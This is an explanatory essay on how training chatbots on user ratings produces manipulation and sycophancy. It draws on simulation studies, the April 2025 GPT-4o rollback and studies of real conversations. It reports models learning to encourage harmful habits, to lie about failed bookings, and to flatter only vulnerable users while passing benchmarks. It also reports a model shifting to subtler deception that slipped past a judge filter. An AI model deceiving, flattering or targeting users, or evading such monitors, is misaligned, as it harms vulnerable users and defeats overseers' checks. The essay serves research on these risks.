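Carroll, Chan and colleagues reviewed definitions of manipulation in philosophy and computer science and found that they differ along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence a person if doing so would have increased its reward in training. Diagrams help determine whether this incentive exists, but that does not settle whether the system manipulated anyone. It may never act on the incentive, or it may manipulate people without one, for example by imitating manipulative passages in its training text.

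Carroll and colleagues treat a system as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning how its behavior will affect some objective. They make no claim about whether the system has a mind, and they hold its designers responsible in any case. One test they discuss is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender would show intent under this test, because it stopped showing users articles they disliked when doing so could not polarize them. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent in large systems, but a definition of manipulation that left out intent would also cover harm that a system causes once by trying something at random.

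Influence is covert to the extent that people do not know how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. This distinction seems too simple. The hotel receptionist is open about her bonus, and her guests could still press red, but they go along with her out of embarrassment, which is hardly coercion but isn't honest persuasion either. Covertness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether a system influenced them can prompt them to say yes.

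Harm is the axis of manipulation that matters most to the person affected, and it depends most on values. One definition holds that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Applying it requires an account of how her life would otherwise have gone, and random recommendations are only one possible baseline. If people left to themselves would have drifted toward more extreme politics, a system that kept them moderate would count as having changed them. Some researchers avoid the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Under that definition, a program that arranges mathematics exercises so that students learn faster would also be manipulative, although its whole purpose is to change what students know.

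The four axes are more useful as separate questions than as a checklist that every case must satisfy. A designer who wants to prevent manipulation can often remove an incentive without defining harm. A regulator assessing a finished product may care more about harm and covertness, and very little about the reward used to train the system.

### Whether trained systems pursue their reward

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made the more basic objection in 2022 that a system trained with rewards need not have reward as its goal. A reward strengthens whatever behavior came before it. The music player that learns to play songs people smile at has acquired a habit of playing certain songs, but this does not mean it would hold a photograph of a smiling face in front of its camera if it could.

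A system's reward is not necessarily its goal, and the formal work largely allows for this difference. Everitt and colleagues describe what an optimal system would do, and a real system may fall well short of that. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between the presence of an incentive and a learner's pursuit of it. Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish a recommender that could learn to tamper with users from one that does.

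A system can behave as an incentive predicts without having reward as a goal. The learner in Krueger and colleagues' game was a single adjustable number that set its chance of defecting. It had no goals and no model of the future, yet when the outer loop copied the best performers, it came to give up reward now for more reward later. Similarly, a chatbot could learn to flatter people because flattery earned high ratings in training, even if it doesn't have high ratings as a goal. The people it flatters would be no better off than if it did.

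Turner's objection is stronger for kinds of influence that a system never tried during training, because rewards can only strengthen behavior that occurs. A program that has never implanted an electrode cannot have been rewarded for it, and its habits may not lead it to such a plan. Yudkowsky's galaxy of smiley faces and Hibbard's machine of 2001 depend on a system that works out new ways to raise its score and chooses the best. The objection does not apply to a system built to plan this way, such as AIXI. Whether ordinary training also produces systems that look for new ways to get reward depends on how they generalize, which a diagram of the incentives does not show.

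### Conditions for an incentive and for acting on it

A system gains by influencing a person's state when all of these hold:

- Its actions can change that state.
- The change affects a reaction that counts toward the reward, or toward whatever selects among versions of the system, and nothing in the calculation removes the credit.
- The reaction comes after the influence takes effect and before the horizon ends.
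- The best plan that uses the influence earns more than the best plan without it, once its costs are included.

The system is likely to act on this incentive if, in addition:

- Training tries the influence often enough to strengthen it, or the system can predict its effects and plan for them.
- The system has enough information and capacity to use it on the right people at the right time.
- No rule, filter or person stops it first.

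## Chatbots trained on users' ratings

A chatbot trained on its users' ratings can meet all of these conditions. Its replies can change a person's mood or beliefs, and people often rate a reply soon after reading it, so influencing them can raise the chatbot's reward even with a very short horizon. Unlike a social feed, the chatbot can write almost anything, and it may have a record of earlier conversations with the same person. In experiments with simulated users, training on ratings has produced outright manipulation. The evidence from real users is less direct, and mainly shows that people give good ratings to some replies that are bad for them.

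### How a thumbs-up becomes a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first takes a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it on examples of ideal responses. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's responses.

Many of these scores have come from paid workers, who compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. The preference model has the same role as Hibbard's recognizer, but it scores text for approval instead of faces for happiness.

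Companies can also train chatbots on the ratings users give with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that these ratings attract companies because they are free and keep arriving. They also measure user satisfaction, which is good for business, and can teach a model what individual users like. However, users normally rate one response at a time, so methods that learn from comparisons don't directly apply. A newer method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a good or bad label for each response.

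Companies can combine ratings with other signals. In a simple version with two signals, the calculation is:

reward = quality score + w × chance of a thumbs-up

The quality score stands for everything else the company wants, such as accuracy, and w is the weight on ratings. Suppose a woman asks the chatbot whether she should leave her job to sell candles, and her plan is poor. An honest reply has a quality score of 0.8 and a 0.5 chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering reply has a quality score of 0.6 and a 0.8 chance of one.

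| Weight on ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.40 |

The flattering reply wins once w is above two-thirds. As with Facebook's emoji, the outcome depends on the weight.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when ratings are the only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with about 8 billion adjustable numbers, which Meta had developed and already trained to behave safely.

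The researchers used other language models to simulate users, because repeatedly releasing a manipulative chatbot to real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. In most of the experiments, a copy of Llama rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these with KTO, had the new version talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. They never reused any of their roughly 128,000 opening situations, so the chatbot could not do well by memorizing answers.

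The conversations were of four kinds:

| Kind | The user's situation | What earns good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Support for the habit | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, a room or a table, but the booking software fails out of sight | Not hearing about the failure | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
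| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Trying it, because it turns out well in the simulation | Leave out the risks and push the user toward it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, the simulated user was a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards who was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to buy more cards. The trained model called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

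Before this training, the model's replies were almost all harmless, except for some in the advice conversations. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. This was surprising because KTO has no special way of searching for new strategies and can only strengthen or weaken replies the model produces. Small differences between mostly harmless replies were apparently enough to start the process, because the more indulgent ones got better ratings and training on those made the next batch even more indulgent.

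The conversations contained only one or two replies from the model, so the manipulation did not depend on long conversations. Williams and colleagues also tried training on conversations with up to ten replies, but the training was unstable and they found no significant increase in harm. They expect better training methods to make manipulation over long conversations more effective, which is plausible, but their experiments don't show it.

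As with Llama, problematic behavior increased in three sizes of Gemma 2, another family of language models. The largest had 27 billion parameters.

### Two gameable users in a hundred

In these first experiments, every simulated user could be led to reward harmful replies. That is realistic for the failed bookings, because no user can see the software's error messages. It is much less realistic for therapy, where many people would rate a difficult truth higher than encouragement they know is bad for them.

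Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into those who were "gameable", meaning that harmful means could lead them to give positive feedback, and those who were not. The model received a short profile of each user, like the notes a chatbot might keep from earlier conversations. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

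An invented example shows why training favors this. Suppose a chatbot has 98 ordinary users and 2 gameable ones. An honest reply earns an average reward of 0.7 from the ordinary users and 0.2 from the gameable ones, while a flattering reply earns 0.4 and 0.9.

| Policy | Each ordinary user | Each gameable user | Average over 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty to all | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.690 |
| Flattery to all | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.410 |
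| Flattery to the two only | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.704 |

The last average is (98 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.9) / 100 = 0.704. If the chatbot could not tell its users apart, honesty would get a much higher average rating than flattery, so the ordinary users' ratings would keep it from flattering the two gameable users. Once it can tell them apart, the ordinary users' ratings no longer affect how it treats the gameable ones.

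Flattery can increase the chatbot's expected reward even when it is uncertain which users are gameable. Suppose a user is gameable with probability p, given the chatbot's information about her. Flattering her gains 0.7 if she is gameable and loses 0.3 if she is not, so flattery has the higher expected reward when 0.7p > 0.3(1 − p), or p > 0.3. A chatbot trained to maximize this reward would therefore flatter everyone in a group where four people in ten are gameable, and the other six would also get worse advice.

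The company sees its average rating rise from 0.690 to 0.704, a small gain it would probably welcome, but the average doesn't show that the whole gain comes from two people. Reading a sample of conversations may also miss this. If 2% of a large population is gameable, a random sample of 50 users has about a 36% chance of including none of them. Standard test questions are even less likely to reveal the problem, because they usually come without a user profile and so don't trigger the flattery.

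Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on one benchmark for toxic language and two for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. For the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users, they were no different from the original model's. The researchers compare the models' behavior to a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular cue triggers, although nobody had planted this one.

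The model learned to target gameable users even without the word "gullible" in their profiles. In follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable. In one, the only difference between the groups was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to exploit the red group even faster. In another, both groups started with identical messages, and the model had to tell them apart as they talked. By the end of training, it gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

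Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. A model normally has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. Users who rate their own conversations have just given the model a lot of information about themselves.

### Attempts to prevent the manipulation

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to remove the harm while still training on users' ratings. The first, mixing standard safety examples into every round of training, made little difference to the therapy model's behavior, even when those examples were as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer relying on those benchmarks would have thought the problem was shrinking.

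The other method used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to read the conversations before each round of training and remove those it classified as harmful, regardless of the user's rating. The researchers tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

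In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model then learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking one whether she was sure about going to New York in such weather. The judge mostly let this through, although its instructions explicitly classed hiding errors from users as deception. Soares predicted this response to patches, in which a system moves to the nearest method that is still allowed. The deception also became harder to discover, because a traveler with a false confirmation will find out at the airport, while one who decided to stay home may never know that the booking had failed.

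In the therapy conversations, by contrast, the judge recognized and removed most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that were left.

Asking a model for its reasons did not help much either. The researchers had one of the therapy models write out its reasoning before it replied, with instructions that pressed it hard to examine its motives. It almost always defended harmful advice by saying it was for the user's own good. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so this is weak evidence that the model had learned to deceive people deliberately. But it suggests that a developer who reads the reasoning may find only sincere-sounding concern for the user.

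### How far the simulations apply

The main limitation, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge, is that the ratings are simulated. They also say that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, since the booking software always fails and harmful choices in the advice conversations lead to good experiences. They argue that the experiments only need to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, and that a few gameable users are enough.

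This is a good defense, but it probably understates how much the simulation simplifies. Its gameable users reliably preferred harmful replies, and every conversation received a rating. Real vulnerable people differ from one another and change their minds, and most conversations never get a rating, so the pattern would be much fainter in a company's data. The simulation also used ratings as the only reward, while OpenAI combines several signals. Llama-3-8B was small even in 2024, and far more capable models now exist. A stronger model should be better at recognizing vulnerable users, but it may also have had safety training that is harder to undo. The experiments can't show which effect is larger.

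Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known real cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful had occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. One was the app of Chai Research, which had published work on rewarding its chatbots for engagement. They say only that such training could have produced the behavior. Companion apps may attract more lonely people than other chatbots do, so these cases might have been more common there with any kind of training.

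### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A much larger case came in spring 2025, when OpenAI added users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company released the update over April 24 and 25. OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

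By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

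The second, from May 2, is more detailed and more cautious about the cause. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to the model's memory of users, and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that each "may have played a part" once they were combined. It believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In the candle example, this corresponds to raising w from 0.5 to 1.

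OpenAI wrote that ratings can favor more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift, but it did not claim that ratings alone had caused it. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally. Neither post reports testing the same update without the new reward, the obvious way to measure how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI had tested the model before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the standard pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed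 the testers' unease against the good results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's measures in trials like this one include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so ratings counted both when the company trained the model and when it decided whether to release it. If flattery raises ratings, a trial that measures ratings will count the flattery as an improvement, however many users take part. As in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, choosing between versions can reward the same influence that training does.

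The update's flattery was easy to notice because so many people saw it. A model that flattered only two users in a hundred might have stayed in use much longer.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if trials with users went well. It said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, would give more weight to hands-on testing, and would sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In the first post, it promised to revise how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily. OpenAI announced these changes within days of the rollback, too soon to report whether they worked.

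Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comments appear in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, was glad that the company had explained what happened. But he considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### What users reward in real conversations

OpenAI's posts don't give figures on how flattery affected its ratings. For Anthropic's chatbot Claude, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratings of potentially harmful conversations with the average. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so they could study real conversations, using software that summarizes them without exposing individual users.

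The study looked for what it calls disempowerment, which covers false beliefs about reality, value judgments that are not really a person's own, and actions that do not fit the person's values. Because someone's values are hard to infer from a transcript, the study mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential for such harm. For example, some users suspected that relatives or colleagues were spying on them, and Claude repeatedly confirmed their growing suspicions. Others asked Claude for messages to send to a partner and apparently sent them word for word.

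Severe cases were rare. A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 and rated 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential for false beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. The classifications were imperfect, and the researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

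Sharma and colleagues studied a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for false beliefs got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations did on average. The same was true of conversations with that level of potential for borrowed value judgments or delegated actions, and the pattern was consistent across subjects.

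The researchers also looked at conversations with signs that the harm had happened. When users had acted against their values or accepted judgments that were not their own, the share of thumbs-up was well below average. These users often expressed regret. Some had sent a message Claude had drafted and wrote afterwards that it did not sound like them. But when users had come to believe something false, the share of thumbs-up remained above average. Most of them still held the belief, so they had no reason to be dissatisfied.

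These comparisons don't show that the harmful part of a conversation earned the good rating. A thumbs-up applies to a whole conversation, and a user may have given it because a message was well written. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues also accept that some users may want to leave decisions to someone else, which isn't necessarily bad for them.

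The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential grew during the period, rising sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. However, the increase happened over several months, and it may reflect changes in who gave ratings or in how willing people were to confide. The study does not attribute the increase to training on ratings.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would favor disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 32 replies to each. A preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers then selected the reply it scored highest from groups of increasing size. Selecting from a larger group optimizes more strongly for the model's score, so if the model favored disempowering replies, they should make up a larger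 share of the selected replies as the groups grew.

The share hardly changed. This is fairly reassuring about the training signal, because users' raw ratings had suggested a clear preference for such conversations and the preference model did not reproduce it. But the preference model did not steer Claude away from them either, and it sometimes selected a disempowering reply when a better one was available. The language model that classified the replies was also inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

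### Experiments on flattering advice

A controlled experiment can show whether flattery itself improves ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments, with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, people read about a conflict, such as a dispute over household responsibilities, and imagined being the person in the wrong. They then read a chatbot's reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In the second, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

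The table shows how the people who got flattering replies differed, on average, from those who got critical ones.

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the replies' quality | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | +13% | +13% |

People also trusted the flattering chatbot more. The results held after the researchers accounted for age, personality and attitudes to AI, so the effect does not seem limited to unusually gullible people. The situation is worse than in the invented example, where the 98 ordinary users preferred honesty and so gave the chatbot an incentive to be honest with them.

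The critical chatbot in the second experiment, however, was instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have done nothing wrong and had good reason to rate this chatbot lower. The experiment shows that people prefer flattery to condemnation, but a chatbot that sympathized with them and then asked how the other person might see the conflict might have been rated as highly as the flattering one. The study also measured participants' intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they later apologized.

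Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, between March and August 2025. Readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writers of 2,000 posts to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science*. They found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and they also reported three experiments with 2,405 participants.

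The models' habit of agreeing does not necessarily come from ratings. Cheng and colleagues think that training for immediate satisfaction has probably made models more flattering, but they did not train any models to test this. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much comes from the text the models first learned from, which includes people flattering each other.

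### Remedies and their effects

The simplest remedy after GPT-4o was to test for sycophancy before release. This should catch a model that flatters everyone, but the 2024 simulations suggest that general tests will miss one that flatters only certain users. To find those cases, developers would have to put the same question to many simulated users, with profiles and conversations like those in the training data. Comparing the answers would show, for example, that a model warns one man about his gambling and encourages another, even when the average looks fine. Outsiders would find this hard because they lack the training data and so may not know which cues matter.

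Reducing the weight on ratings also helps, but the weight has to fall furthest to protect the most gameable users. In the candle example, the honest answer scores higher whenever w is below two-thirds, so a weight of 0.5 is low enough. Suppose a gameable user asks the same question. The quality scores are still 0.8 for the honest answer and 0.6 for the flattering one, but his chance of giving a thumbs-up is 0.2 for honesty and 0.9 for flattery. At a weight of 0.5, the honest answer scores 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.90 and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.05. The weight has to fall below about 0.29 before he gets an honest answer. A company that lowers the weight only until typical users stop complaining may therefore stop too early.

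Companies could also ask for ratings later, or ask people to look back on a conversation before rating it. As with the bank customer who asked about a mortgage, this helps only when people discover the harm. In the Claude data, it would probably identify the messages that people regretted sending, but not most of the false beliefs, which people still held. OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight has the same limitation, and OpenAI does not specify in its posts how it would measure it.

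Other proposals do not rely on the user's satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues suggest preference models that score whether a reply supports the person's own judgment, and chatbots that occasionally ask users how they are being affected. Cheng and colleagues suggest warnings in the interface, hoping that people will value flattery less once they recognize it. None of these papers tests its suggestions. The measured effects in this literature come from simulations by Williams and colleagues, in which filtering helped in some settings and made the manipulation subtler in others. They advise against optimizing user feedback, though they expect companies to keep doing it for financial reasons.

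According to Sharma and colleagues, by January 2026 companies relied less on human feedback alone and often also trained models on examples generated from written principles for how an assistant should behave. Human feedback was still central, however, and most of the data captured what people preferred before they could know how the advice would turn out.
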